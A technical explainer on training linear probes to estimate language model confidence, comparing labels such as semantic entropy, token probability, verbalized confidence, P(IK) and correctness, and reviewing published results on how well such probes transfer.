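# What Counts as Language Model Confidence When Training a Probe

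## How a confidence probe is trained, and six labels it can be given

A confidence probe is a small classifier or regression trained on a language model's internal numbers to estimate how confident the model is. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so a developer who wants a system to hold back doubtful answers, or pass them to a person, needs a measure of confidence other than the tone of the text. Without a probe, the developer can read the probabilities the model gives to its own words, ask the same question many times and check whether the answers agree, or ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. A probe adds almost no computation when it is used, because the model already computes the numbers while producing its answer, and it may pick up information that never reaches the text. Its main limitation is that only someone who has the model's weights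 can see those numbers.

Before training a probe, researchers also have to choose its label, which is the quantity it should predict. They have used several different labels and called them all confidence. One group trains a probe to predict whether an answer is correct, another to predict the percentage the model will state, and a third to predict how much the model's answers vary. Each probe can predict its own label accurately and still give a different reading from the others on the same question.

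### Fitting the probe

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes each token through a stack of layers. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has 62 layers. At each layer, the model holds a vector of thousands of numbers for each token position, called the hidden state. The model uses the last layer's hidden state to compute a probability for every token that might come next. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token each time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so repeated runs can give different answers. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw, and a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged.

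To build a probe, a researcher runs the model on some thousands of questions, stores the hidden state h at one chosen layer and token position for each question, and attaches a label y to each hidden state. The probe is usually linear: it multiplies every number in h by a weight, adds the results, and adds a constant b. For a yes-or-no label the standard choice is logistic regression, which turns the sum into a probability:

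p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

For a label on a continuous scale it is ridge regression, which chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise

Σ (y − w·h − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the training questions. The term with λ penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights and only a few thousand questions can reproduce its training labels from accidents of the sample.

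Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, took hidden states from Gemma 3 27B on 3,000 items of TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with reference answers, and rescaled each coordinate to a common mean and spread. They fitted a penalised logistic regression to predict whether the answer was correct and a ridge regression to predict the confidence that the model stated. They scored the probes by five-fold cross-validation, which tests each fifth of the data with a probe fitted on the other four fifths. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, instead fitted ridge probes on a training set of questions, chose λ from a wide range of values by performance on a validation set, and kept a separate test set for the final evaluation.

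Researchers also have to choose a layer, because the quality of a probe changes with depth. They commonly fit one probe per layer. *RAPTOR* (2026), which tests linear probes on concepts such as sarcasm and hateful speech rather than confidence, reports both the average accuracy over all layers and the accuracy at the layer that did best on validation data. Choosing the layer on separate validation data matters because if someone fits 62 probes and reports the best test accuracy, that result is partly luck.

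The value of λ affects the direction of a linear probe's weights as well as its test score. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compares this direction with one found by intervention, that is, by altering hidden states and observing the change in the model's output. In its two test cases, one of them on birth years in the older model Llama-2-7B, probes without a penalty were almost at right angles to the interventional direction (84.7° and 89.8°), while ridge probes with a well-chosen λ were much closer to it (26.3° and 28.9°). Neither case concerns confidence, and the researchers used the interventions to choose λ, a check that is missing when λ is chosen by validation score. But the result is a reason not to read much into the direction of a carelessly fitted probe.

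Even a good probe shows only that the hidden state contains information about the label. Interventions are needed to determine whether the model uses that information. For example, Kumaran and colleagues could decode both correctness and stated confidence at token positions where altering the hidden state did not change the confidence the model later stated.

### Scoring the probe

Four measures recur in this literature. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, such as a correct answer, gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score doesn't change it.

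Calibration error asks whether the probabilities match observed frequencies. The evaluator sorts the predictions into bins, compares the average probability in each bin with the share of cases that came true, and averages the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) · |share correct in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and n is the total. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, divided the scale from 0 to 1 into ten bins of equal width. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each. The two methods can give different values for the same predictions, so small differences between the values reported in different papers mean little.

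The Brier score is the mean of (p − c)², where p is the predicted probability of an event and c is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a probe that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The score rewards both calibration and discrimination. R squared (R²) applies to labels on a continuous scale. It equals 1 minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average label. An R² of 1 means the probe predicts the labels exactly, and 0 means it does no better than guessing the average.

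A useless probe can score well on one of these measures. Suppose a model answers 70% of a set of questions correctly, and a probe returns 0.7 for every question. The probe's calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its output does not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

An AUROC also depends on which outcome the probe is asked to predict. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports AUROCs for the same probes on two outcomes, their own training label, which concerned the variety of the model's answers, and whether an answer was wrong. A high AUROC on one does not guarantee a high AUROC on the other, and a high AUROC on the training label does not show that the probe has found anything like confidence. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that includes many answerable by yes or no, Kossen and colleagues obtained very high values for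 Llama-2-7B even from early layers. They suspected that the probes were merely recognising the question type, which would be enough to do well because yes-or-no questions leave little room for variety. Testing on held-out questions from the same collection does not expose this shortcut, because it works on those questions too, but testing on a different collection may.

### Where in the text to take the hidden state

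These models process text from left to right, so a hidden state can reflect only the tokens up to and including its own position. The choice of position therefore determines how much of the text the probe can draw on.

At the last token of the prompt, the model has processed the question and any instructions but has not generated any of the answer. A probe at this position lets a system decline a question without generating an answer. Miao and Ungar recorded hidden states both here and at the last generated token, and worked with the prompt position for this practical reason. However, if the model samples its answer, the hidden state at this position does not determine which answer will follow. Suppose the label is the correctness of one sampled answer, and the same prompt leads to a correct answer three times in ten. The hidden state is identical in all ten cases, so both squared error and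 logistic loss are smallest when the probe outputs 0.3, the average of the labels. A probe trained at this position on the correctness of sampled answers thus learns to estimate the model's chance of answering the question correctly. Greedy answers are an exception, since the prompt fully determines them.

A second option is to use the last token of the answer. By then the model has processed the question and the whole answer, so the probe can respond to the answer itself. Kossen and colleagues took hidden states both here and at the end of the prompt. They call this token the "second last token" because an end-of-text marker follows it. But the token is part of the answer and may be the final piece of a surname or a date, so its hidden state will carry that content along with any assessment of the answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that they could shift the model's stated confidence by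 altering hidden states at this position, but left it out of their later analyses because it mixes content with assessment.

They preferred the first token after the answer, which in their prompts was a line break. By that point the model has processed the complete answer, and the line break adds no content. In their main prompt, the request for a confidence rating came after the line break, so the hidden state there could not reflect the request. For Gemma 3 27B, a ridge probe predicted the stated confidence with an R² of about 0.2 at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, and about 0.75 at the line break after it. A comparison between two labels must therefore use the same position for both, or it may only measure the effect of position.

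### The labels and how to collect them

To see how the labels differ, suppose a quiz asks who designed a certain bridge, and the reference answer is architect B. The model's greedy answer is architect A, and it gives the three tokens of that name probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95, in order. Of ten answers sampled at temperature 1, six mean A, three mean B and one means C. When asked how confident it is in its greedy answer, the model outputs "90%".

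Token probability is the simplest label to collect, because the model computes it in the course of writing. For each possible token the last layer yields a raw score z, and the probability of token t is

p(t) = exp(z_t / T) / Σ exp(z_v / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature. For the bridge question, the first token gives a label of 0.5.

A token's probability is easiest to interpret in multiple-choice questions, where a single token such as the letter B stands for a whole answer. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, working with models of up to 52 billion parameters, found these letter probabilities well calibrated for their largest models, provided that the prompt listed the options with letters. They did not expect the same of open answers, where the probability is split between right answers such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US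 president", so a low value can reflect a choice of wording. Later training also changes the label. Their models tuned with human feedback appeared badly calibrated, and dividing the raw scores by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on the three evaluations they tried. Those results are from 2022, but the probability depends on the temperature T by definition, whatever the model.

Anyone who can read a model's hidden states can also read its token probabilities directly, so a probe trained on this label saves no computation at the last layer. Researchers more often use the probability as a baseline, to check whether a probe trained on another label captures any information beyond it.

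Sequence likelihood extends the idea from one token to a whole answer. It is the product of the token probabilities,

p(answer) = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ)

with each factor conditional on the question and the tokens already written. The bridge answer has a sequence likelihood of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.43. In practice researchers add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, which gives the same ordering.

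The trouble with the product is length. Every further token multiplies it by a number below 1, and so an answer of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.95, ends at about 0.36, lower than a one-word answer on which the model was evenly split. Kadavath and colleagues noted that in programming tasks the harder problems naturally need longer answers, which would make length a confounding variable, and they therefore averaged over tokens rather than summing. The usual adjustment takes the mean of the log-probabilities:

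adjusted log-likelihood = (1/n) × [ln p(t₁) + … + ln p(tₙ)]

Raising e to this power converts it back to a probability per token, which is about 0.75 for the bridge question. However, easy tokens can inflate this adjusted figure. In the example, the uncertainty was in the first token, where the model chose between architects, and the two easy tokens that completed the name raised the average. If the model had put the name in a sentence with ten more tokens at 0.99 each, the adjusted figure would have risen to about 0.93, even with the probability of the name unchanged.

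Kumaran and colleagues guarded against this by computing the adjusted mean alongside other summaries of the same token probabilities, including the minimum, the variance and the values for the first and last tokens. Hobelsberger and colleagues kept the unadjusted sum, cut off extreme values at the 98th percentile and rescaled the rest to run from 0 to 1. This makes scores easier to compare with other measures, but an answer's label then depends on which other answers are in the data.

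Semantic entropy measures how widely the model's sampled answers are spread over different meanings. Kossen and colleagues adopted it from work by Farquhar and colleagues in *Nature*. They had the model write one greedy answer and stored a hidden state from it, then sampled ten more answers at temperature 1 and clustered them by meaning. Two answers went into the same cluster if a second language model judged that each entailed the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" would share a cluster, but "In London" and "in England" would not, since only the first entails the second. Each new answer joined the first cluster containing a match, or started a new cluster if there was none.

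If a share p_k of the sampled answers falls into cluster k, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

With shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the bridge question has an entropy of 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The entropy of ten samples can range from 0, if they all have the same meaning, to ln 10, about 2.30, if each has a different meaning. A fuller version adds up sequence likelihoods within each cluster instead of counting answers. Counting works without access to token probabilities and avoids the problem of answer length.

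This calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so the entropy would still be 0.90 if architect A had been right. A researcher can therefore collect the label for any question, even one that nobody has written an answer to. Sampling ten times takes a lot of compute, but a probe requires it only during training.

Kossen and colleagues trained on a label of high or low entropy instead of the entropy itself. To set the threshold, they split the training questions into two groups so as to minimize the total squared distance between each question's entropy and its group's average. Whether 0.90 nats counts as high for the bridge question therefore depends on the other questions in the set. The logistic regression still returns a probability between 0 and 1, so its output retains some gradation.

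Verbalized confidence is the number or phrase that the model gives when asked how confident it is. For the bridge question, it is 0.9. The wording and timing of the request matter. Hobelsberger and colleagues asked for an answer and a rating from 0 to 100 together. Kumaran and colleagues showed the model the question and its own earlier answer, then asked it to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" for a probability below 0.1 to "Almost certain" for one above 0.9. They used the midpoint of each phrase's range as the label, so "Highly likely" (0.8 to 0.9) became 0.85. In one condition, Miao and Ungar asked the model to rate its chance of solving a problem and told it not to solve it. All three ratings are called verbalized confidence, although the first two are about an answer and the last is about a question.

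Verbalized confidence has two practical defects as a training label. First, it tends to bunch at the top of the scale, and if nearly all labels are close to 1, a probe has little variation to learn from. Hobelsberger and colleagues found that a small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, stated an average confidence of 98.8% on grade-school mathematics problems but got 65.1% right. On TriviaQA, its average confidence was 68.1% and its accuracy was 50.1%. Second, verbalized confidence is unstable. When Kumaran and colleagues collected ratings for the same questions and answers in two separate runs, the ratings correlated at 0.63, which is moderate agreement. Some of a probe's error will therefore come from differences between labels that would have disappeared in another run or with a slightly different prompt.

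Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), a related form of self-assessment. The model first answers a question. A new prompt then presents the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is true or false, with the two choices given as lettered options. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the letter for "True". Like verbalized confidence, this method asks the model directly for a judgement, but like token probability, it takes the result from the model's probabilities rather than its text. In their experiments, the values were close to 50% and poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no worked examples. Adding examples improved calibration, and on short-answer tasks, first showing the model several of its other sampled answers also helped. P(True) can serve as a label for training a probe, but researchers mostly use it as a baseline to compare their probes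 against.

P(IK) is the probability that the model knows the answer, the letters standing for "I know". Kadavath and colleagues define the true value for a question as the share of answers sampled at temperature 1 that are correct. For the bridge question it is three out of ten, or 0.3. They sampled 30 answers per question, and if 20 were correct they entered the question into the training data 30 times, 20 times with the label "knows" and 10 times with the label "does not know". This is the same as training on the fraction. With k correct answers out of n, the total loss for the question is

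−k ln p − (n − k) ln(1 − p)

and it is smallest at p = k/n. Strictly speaking their predictor was not a probe, because they trained the whole language model together with the added output. Miao and Ungar took over the idea of the label, with 50 samples per question, and fitted ridge regressions to the hidden states of a model that they left unchanged.

The number of samples limits the precision of the label. If the true chance of a correct answer is 0.3, the share observed in ten samples will typically miss it by about 0.14, in 30 samples by about 0.08 and in 50 by about 0.06. Even a probe that predicted the true chance exactly would therefore not reach an R² of 1. Turning the share into a yes-or-no label also requires a threshold. For most of their comparisons, Kadavath and colleagues counted a question as known if more than half of the samples were correct. On a set of mathematics problems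 where few questions passed that threshold, they sometimes lowered it to a quarter. The bridge question would count as known only under the lower threshold.

The correctness label is 1 if a particular answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The greedy answer to the bridge question gets 0. If the researcher had stored one sampled answer instead, the label would have been 1 in three cases out of ten, so the correctness of a single sampled answer is an estimate of P(IK) from one draw. But if the hidden state is taken after the answer, the probe can use it to identify which of the ten answers was given, and the label then includes information about that answer that P(IK) loses by averaging.

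Deciding whether an answer matches the reference is harder than the definition suggests. Kadavath and colleagues compared strings for trivia and ran tests for code. Kossen and colleagues measured word overlap with the reference for short answers and used GPT-4 to compare long ones. Grading may mark a correct answer wrong if it uses unexpected words, and a probe will then learn the quirks of the grading method along with the model's errors. P(IK) has the same problem because it is an average of these marks.

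### Three questions that sort the labels

The labels differ in whether they describe the question or one particular answer, whether collecting them requires a reference answer, and whether it requires repeated sampling.

| Label | Bridge question | What it describes | Reference answer? | Repeated sampling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.5 | One token of one answer | No | No |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.43 (0.75 per token) | One answer | No | No |
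| Semantic entropy | 0.90 nats | The question | No | Yes |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.9 | An answer or the question, depending on the prompt | No | No |
| P(IK) | 0.3 | The question | Yes | Yes |
| Correctness | 0 | One answer | Yes | No |

P(True) would belong with sequence likelihood, because it concerns one answer and needs neither a reference nor, in its basic form, further samples. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) divide fifteen methods for estimating confidence in a similar way in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*. They classify the entropies as question-level measures, and verbalized confidence and sequence probability as answer-level measures. They also separate out methods such as P(True), which need a second exchange with the model after it has answered. Another of their answer-level measures is consistency, the share of samples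 that agree with the given answer, which would be 0.6 for the bridge question.

The numbers in the table are not directly comparable because they don't share a scale. Entropy rises with uncertainty, while the other labels fall, and it has no fixed upper limit. The likelihood of 0.43 is lower than the 0.6 share of samples that mean A partly because the likelihood covers only one wording, while the 0.6 covers all of them. The labels in the example still disagree, since a threshold of 0.5 would release the answer if applied to the verbalized figure but stop it if applied to P(IK).

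Semantic entropy and P(IK) both rely on sampling, but only P(IK) needs a reference answer, which separates them more sharply than their shared method might suggest. Wang and colleagues give an example with two questions that the model answers correctly in 18 of 20 samples, so P(IK) is 0.9 for both. When asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, the model gives acetaminophen in all 18 correct samples. When asked for an over-the-counter headache drug, it gives acetaminophen in six and ibuprofen in twelve. Agreement with the answer acetaminophen is therefore 0.9 for the first question but 0.3 for the second. Semantic entropy would be higher for the second question, because it treats a difference between two correct answers like any other difference. In the bridge question, six samples agree on an architect who did not design the bridge, so their agreement is a misleading sign of correctness.

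### What the label should be

The choice of label reflects one of three views of what confidence is. On one view, a model is confident to the extent that its own answers agree, whether or not they are true. Kossen and colleagues argue for training probes to predict the spread of these answers because it is a property of the model, which its hidden states should contain, while correctness also depends on external and possibly noisy information. Semantic entropy measures this spread most directly. Token probability and sequence likelihood are closely related, since they come from the same distribution over answers and measure the share of one wording in it.

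Others define confidence as the probability of being right, and train the probe on P(IK) or correctness. They argue that people use confidence to decide whether to rely on an answer, so it should reflect how likely the answer is to be wrong. Entropy can fail to do this, since a model that repeats one false answer ten times has an entropy of zero. Training on P(IK) or correctness requires questions with trustworthy reference answers, and the probe may learn which topics in its training data are easy instead of anything about the model's knowledge.

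On the remaining view, confidence is the percentage the model states and whether it answers or holds back. Miao and Ungar point out that the stated percentage is also the main way an ordinary user learns of the model's uncertainty. They regard it as a faulty readout, to be corrected with a probe for accuracy. But someone who wants to predict or explain the model's behaviour needs a probe that predicts the stated percentage, faults included, and a probe that returned 0.9 for the bridge question would have read the model faithfully.

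## The case for labelling by the spread of the model's own answers

In 2024, Kossen and colleagues made the main case for using semantic entropy as a training label. They argued that hidden states should encode uncertainty cleanly because it is a property of the model, whereas a correctness label depends on outside information. The entropy label also needs no reference answers, so a developer can collect it for questions from real users.

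This label assumes that a model answers consistently when it has learned a fact and inconsistently when it hasn't. A model that has learned the capital of France will answer "Paris" every time, while one that hasn't might answer Naples, then Rome, then Berlin. The assumption can fail because a model may give the same false answer every time, which a later section covers, or give different answers that are all true.

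### Meaning and wording

Token probability and sequence likelihood also come from the model alone, and they cost less to collect. Kossen and colleagues prefer semantic entropy because the cheaper measures mix uncertainty about what is true with uncertainty about how to phrase it. Suppose a model always answers that the capital of France is Paris, but is equally likely to write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Each wording then has a sequence likelihood of only 1/3, and the entropy over wordings is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. The semantic entropy is zero. In general, the entropy over exact wordings is a sum of two parts:

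H(wording) = H(meaning) + H(wording | meaning)

Semantic entropy leaves out the second part, which is the average uncertainty about phrasing once the meaning is fixed. In the bridge example, the semantic entropy was 0.90 nats. If the model had three equally common ways of writing architect A's name and only one way of writing each of the others, the entropy over wordings would be 0.90 + 0.6 × ln 3, or about 1.56 nats. About 40% of that total would come from phrasing rather than uncertainty about who designed the bridge.

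The argument is sound in principle, but it is unclear how much it matters for short answers. Hobelsberger and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA and obtained an AUROC of 0.841 for detecting correct answers with sequence likelihood, against 0.793 for agreement between sampled answers. On SQuAD, where the model answers from a supplied passage, they obtained 0.836 and 0.758. They measured agreement by the average similarity between samples, not by semantic entropy. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found the opposite order with the same model on TriviaQA, with 0.884 for semantic entropy and 0.664 for likelihood. They averaged the log-likelihood over the tokens of the answer, while Hobelsberger and colleagues summed it. If the model's wrong answers tend to be longer than its right ones, summing lowers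 their scores and so helps to detect errors, an advantage that averaging removes. That could account for much of the gap between 0.841 and 0.664, although the two groups' prompts and grading also differed.

### Training the entropy probes

Kossen and colleagues trained what they call semantic entropy probes on questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and NQ Open, which contains questions people typed into a search engine. They used Llama-2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters, Llama-3-70B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3 Mini, all released in 2023 or 2024. They computed the entropy from ten sampled answers to each question, as described in the previous section. To determine which answers meant the same, they used DeBERTa-Large, a small entailment model, for short answers and GPT-3.5 for full sentences.

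The next step was to label each entropy high or low. Suppose five training questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 1.6 and 2.0. If the threshold is between 0.33 and 1.6, the squared distances from each entropy to its group's average add up to about 0.15. Any other split gives a total above 1.5. The method chooses the threshold with the smallest total, so it falls in the gap between low and high entropies when there is one. Kossen and colleagues also tried dividing the questions into equal halves, which did slightly worse, and using graded labels instead of two, which didn't improve results in early tests.

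The probes in their main tables take five adjacent layers together as input. For comparison, they trained probes of the same form to predict whether the greedy answer was correct. Both kinds of probe used 2,000 training questions for short answers and 1,000 for long ones.

The entropy probes predicted their own label well. For short answers, AUROC ranged from 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and the dataset, and generally rose towards the later layers. Probes that read the hidden state before the model had written anything did only slightly worse. For longer answers, the best results more often came from middle layers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the final layers mainly help choose the next word, which usually has little to do with whether the answer as a whole is uncertain.

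They also found that high or low entropy was easier to predict than correctness, and they treat this as evidence that hidden states capture entropy better. The comparison is uneven, because they chose the entropy threshold that best separated the two groups, whereas correctness has no threshold to adjust. The entropy label also summarises ten samples, while the correctness label describes a single answer. They did not test P(IK), which would have been a closer comparison because it also averages over samples.

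To check that the probes were not relying on accidental features of the questions, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer before each TriviaQA question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. An entropy probe that had never been trained on prompts with passages gave estimated probabilities of high entropy that clustered around 0.9 without the passage and dropped with it. This is good evidence that the probe tracks something real about the model's state, but that could be the chance of being right rather than entropy, because the passage changed both. The 26% starting accuracy is also puzzling, because the paper elsewhere reports 64.8% for the same model on TriviaQA with short answers. The passage test may have used a different prompt or a harder subset, in which case the fall in entropy under the usual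 conditions would be smaller.

BioASQ needs separate treatment because it has many yes-or-no questions. As the previous section described, these seem to have let a probe on Llama-2-7B score well just by recognising the question type. They also make it difficult to use one entropy threshold for all questions. A model evenly divided between "yes" and "no" is as uncertain as it can be, but its entropy is only ln 2, or 0.69. That is lower than the 0.90 for the bridge question, where the model clearly favoured one architect. With any threshold between these two values, the even split counts as low entropy and the bridge question as high.

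### Familiar and unseen tasks

A semantic entropy probe is useful for catching errors only if its output also predicts whether answers are wrong. Kossen and colleagues found that probes trained on entropy labels and probes trained on correctness labels predicted errors about equally well on questions from the same collection as the training data. The average difference in AUROC ranged from 2.0 points in favour of correctness labels to 2.8 points in favour of entropy labels, depending on the model. This result is notable because the entropy probes were trained without reference answers.

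The entropy probes outperformed the other probes on collections they had not been trained on. Their average lead was 10.5 points for Mistral-7B, 9.9 for Phi-3 Mini, 7.7 for Llama-2-7B and 6.2 for Llama-3-70B. For Llama-2-70B, it was 7.9 points with short answers and 2.2 with long ones. Neither kind of probe matched methods that sample ten answers for every new question, including semantic entropy itself.

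The paper describes this test in two incompatible ways. According to a figure caption, the researchers trained each probe on all the collections except the one used for testing. According to the main text and the appendix, they trained each probe on one collection and tested it on the others. The appendix explicitly applies the second description to the tables and bar charts, so the leads above come from probes trained on only one collection.

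Training on a single collection is the hardest condition for a correctness probe, because the probe can learn any feature that happens to separate right from wrong answers in that collection. If the model is good at geography and poor at sport, for instance, the probe may learn to recognise sport questions. Most developers would pool several collections, which makes such shortcuts less reliable. The figure with the conflicting caption might have shown whether the lead remains after pooling, but it is unclear which procedure produced the figure.

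Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations for the lead. Their original argument is that entropy is internal to the model and so is easier to read from hidden states in any setting. They also suggest that correctness probes learn features specific to their training collection, much like the sport questions. The second explanation would be enough to account for the lead by itself, and it is as much an objection to narrow training data as to the correctness label.

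Grading may also have contributed, because Kossen and colleagues judged short answers by word overlap with the reference answer. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained correctness probes on Qwen-3-8B with labels from three sources, including a word-overlap score and a language model judge, while keeping the evaluation labels fixed. The judge's labels produced the best probes throughout. On SciQ, a set of science questions, a standard overlap score agreed with a human grader on only 55% of answers, against 94% for the judge. Some of the correctness probes' deficit in 2024 could therefore come from bad labels, which supports the claim that correctness labels are noisy but also shows that the noise is avoidable. Bad labels can't explain the whole deficit, because the entropy probes still led by 6.2 points when GPT-4o graded long answers from Llama-3-70B.

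The choice of layers probably does not explain the entropy probe's lead. Kossen and colleagues (2024) selected layers separately for each kind of probe, based on its performance on familiar data. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the entropy probe used layers 28 to 32 and the correctness probe used layers 12 to 16. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports that probes on middle layers transfer to new data better than probes on the final layer, though the two differ little on familiar data. If that holds here, the choice of layers should have helped the correctness probe, at least in Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-70B, where it used earlier layers than the entropy probe. The same paper reports that probes transfer better when they combine hidden states from all the tokens of an answer than when they use one token. Both kinds of probe in Kossen and colleagues' comparison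 used one token, so both may have transferred worse than they could have.

### Tests on newer models

The closest later comparison is by Phillips and colleagues, who trained entropy probes and correctness probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt in four models: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B. They used a language model to grade the answers and set the entropy threshold at the median for the training questions. The table shows the AUROC for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the four models, for both probes and for semantic entropy computed directly from sampled answers. MedicalQA consists of medical exam questions rewritten to have open-ended answers.

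| Collection | Entropy probe | Correctness probe | Sampled semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.745 | 0.801 | 0.826 |
| BioASQ | 0.723 | 0.721 | 0.760 |
| MedicalQA | 0.610 | 0.659 | 0.702 |

The correctness probe did better in nine of the twelve pairings of model and collection, and the three exceptions were all on BioASQ. The largest gap on TriviaQA was in Qwen3 4B, at 0.888 against 0.779. Each collection had 1,000 questions, 15% of them for testing, so each figure has a standard error of about 0.04, and several of the differences are smaller than that. Still, correctness labels now seem to have a modest advantage on familiar tasks, whereas the two kinds of label were about equal in 2024. Better grading is a plausible reason for the change.

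All these probes were tested on the collection they had been trained on. Srey and colleagues tested theirs on unfamiliar collections, using two models and seven collections, but trained them all on correctness labels. Neither study therefore repeats the comparison that the 2024 case most depends on, and the advantage of entropy labels on unseen tasks has still been shown only for older models.

Srey and colleagues measured how far correctness probes now transfer. They set out to vary one design choice at a time, because earlier work had changed the inputs, the training data and the tests together. They sorted the collections by format: short open answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. On Qwen-3-8B, a linear probe on the last layer had an average AUROC of 0.792 on a new collection in the same format, but only 0.603 on a new format, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The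 four collections of 2024 mostly ask for short open answers, so moving between them is closer to the first case. If a correctness probe with well-graded labels loses little there, an entropy probe has less room to improve on it. A more robust label would help most when the format changes, but no one has published results for an entropy probe on these tests.

Srey and colleagues also found that robustness can come from the probe's inputs. One of their probes replaced the hidden state with three numbers: two measures of how much the hidden states differ from layer to layer, and the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. With correctness still as the label, this probe scored 0.760 on new collections in the same format and 0.746 on new formats, though it did worse than a hidden-state probe on familiar data. The ranking of inputs changed considerably on Gemma 3 12B, so these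 inputs can't be assumed to work as well on other models. Still, the result undermines the argument that correctness is the wrong label because correctness probes transfer badly.

Entropy labels also need no reference answers, which is an advantage regardless of the transfer results. A developer could sample answers to real user questions and train an entropy probe on the material it will be used on. Kossen and colleagues propose going further and using unlabelled text in bulk. How much work this saves depends on how many graded answers a correctness probe needs. Srey and colleagues found that 128 to 256 were enough for most of the achievable performance within a collection. Grading that many is a small job for one domain, but a large one if it has to be repeated for many. Their probe trained on 256 graded claims from biographies written by Qwen-3-8B scored 0.782 on further claims from the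 same set, but averaged 0.620 on eight other sets of text about people, cities, films and similar subjects.

On those eight sets, sampled semantic entropy averaged 0.668 for Qwen-3-8B without any graded examples. Across the models tested, it beat probes that had learned correctness from the last-layer hidden states of short benchmark answers by 4 to 9 points. This supports the view that the spread of a model's answers remains informative where learned judgements of correctness become unreliable. The results give weaker support for measuring spread in meaning rather than wording. Next-token entropy, averaged over each claim, requires only a single answer, but it scored higher than semantic entropy for Qwen-3-8B (0.682 against 0.668) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.662 against 0.634), and lower only for Gemma 3 12B. The semantic entropy scores also come from directly sampling five answers per question,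 and a probe trained to imitate semantic entropy would probably lose some of the signal.

### Questions with several correct answers

As the headache drugs example showed, semantic entropy also rises when a model varies between correct answers, and the rise can be large. A model that knows six winners of a prize and picks among them at random when asked to name one is always right, so its P(IK) is 1. Its semantic entropy is ln 6, or 1.79 nats, though ten samples would usually give a somewhat lower estimate. Llama-2-7B averaged a similar 1.84 nats in the passage test, when it was wrong about three times in four.

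Wang and colleagues measured this effect with 12,000 questions that had one, two, four or six correct answers. They varied the number of correct answers while keeping the type of question the same, for example by asking for one person who had received a certain award and widening the range of years. For Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy rose from 48.0% with one correct answer to 61.7% with six, while a confidence score based on semantic entropy fell from 60.8 to 45.2 on a scale of 100. Confidence also fell with most of the other methods they tried, but it fell less when the model judged its answer in a second step. P(True), for example, went from 79.2 to 75.4.

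The effect was stronger in larger models. When questions had six correct answers rather than one, agreement among samples was 15.4 points lower in Llama-3.1-70B and 5.6 points lower in the 8B version. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to knowledge, since a larger model has more correct answers to choose from. If they are right, the entropy label marks a model as less confident on these questions because it has learned more answers, and the problem will grow as models improve.

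Wang and colleagues did not train probes, but a probe that accurately predicted the entropy of answers to these questions would reproduce the error. Most questions used to develop entropy probes have one accepted answer, so testing on them would not reveal the error. A developer can train only on such questions, but users will still ask questions that have many good answers, such as where to eat or how to fix a bug. Wang and colleagues propose adding up the sequence likelihoods of the sampled answers instead of measuring their disagreement, so that several likely answers increase confidence. This removes the penalty for variety, but it also stops treating variety as a sign of ignorance, so several likely wrong answers would increase confidence too.

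### Sampling, clustering and post-training

Kossen and colleagues describe semantic entropy as an inherent property of the model, but its measured value also depends on sampling settings such as temperature. Suppose that, in the bridge example, the first token decides which architect the model will name, and the probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The entropy is then 0.90. It falls to 0.76 at a temperature of 0.7 and to 0.59 at 0.5, although the model itself has not changed. Kossen and colleagues used temperature 1, but they also limited each draw to the 50 most probable tokens and, within those, to the most probable ones that together make up 90% of the probability, which removes rare answers from the sample.

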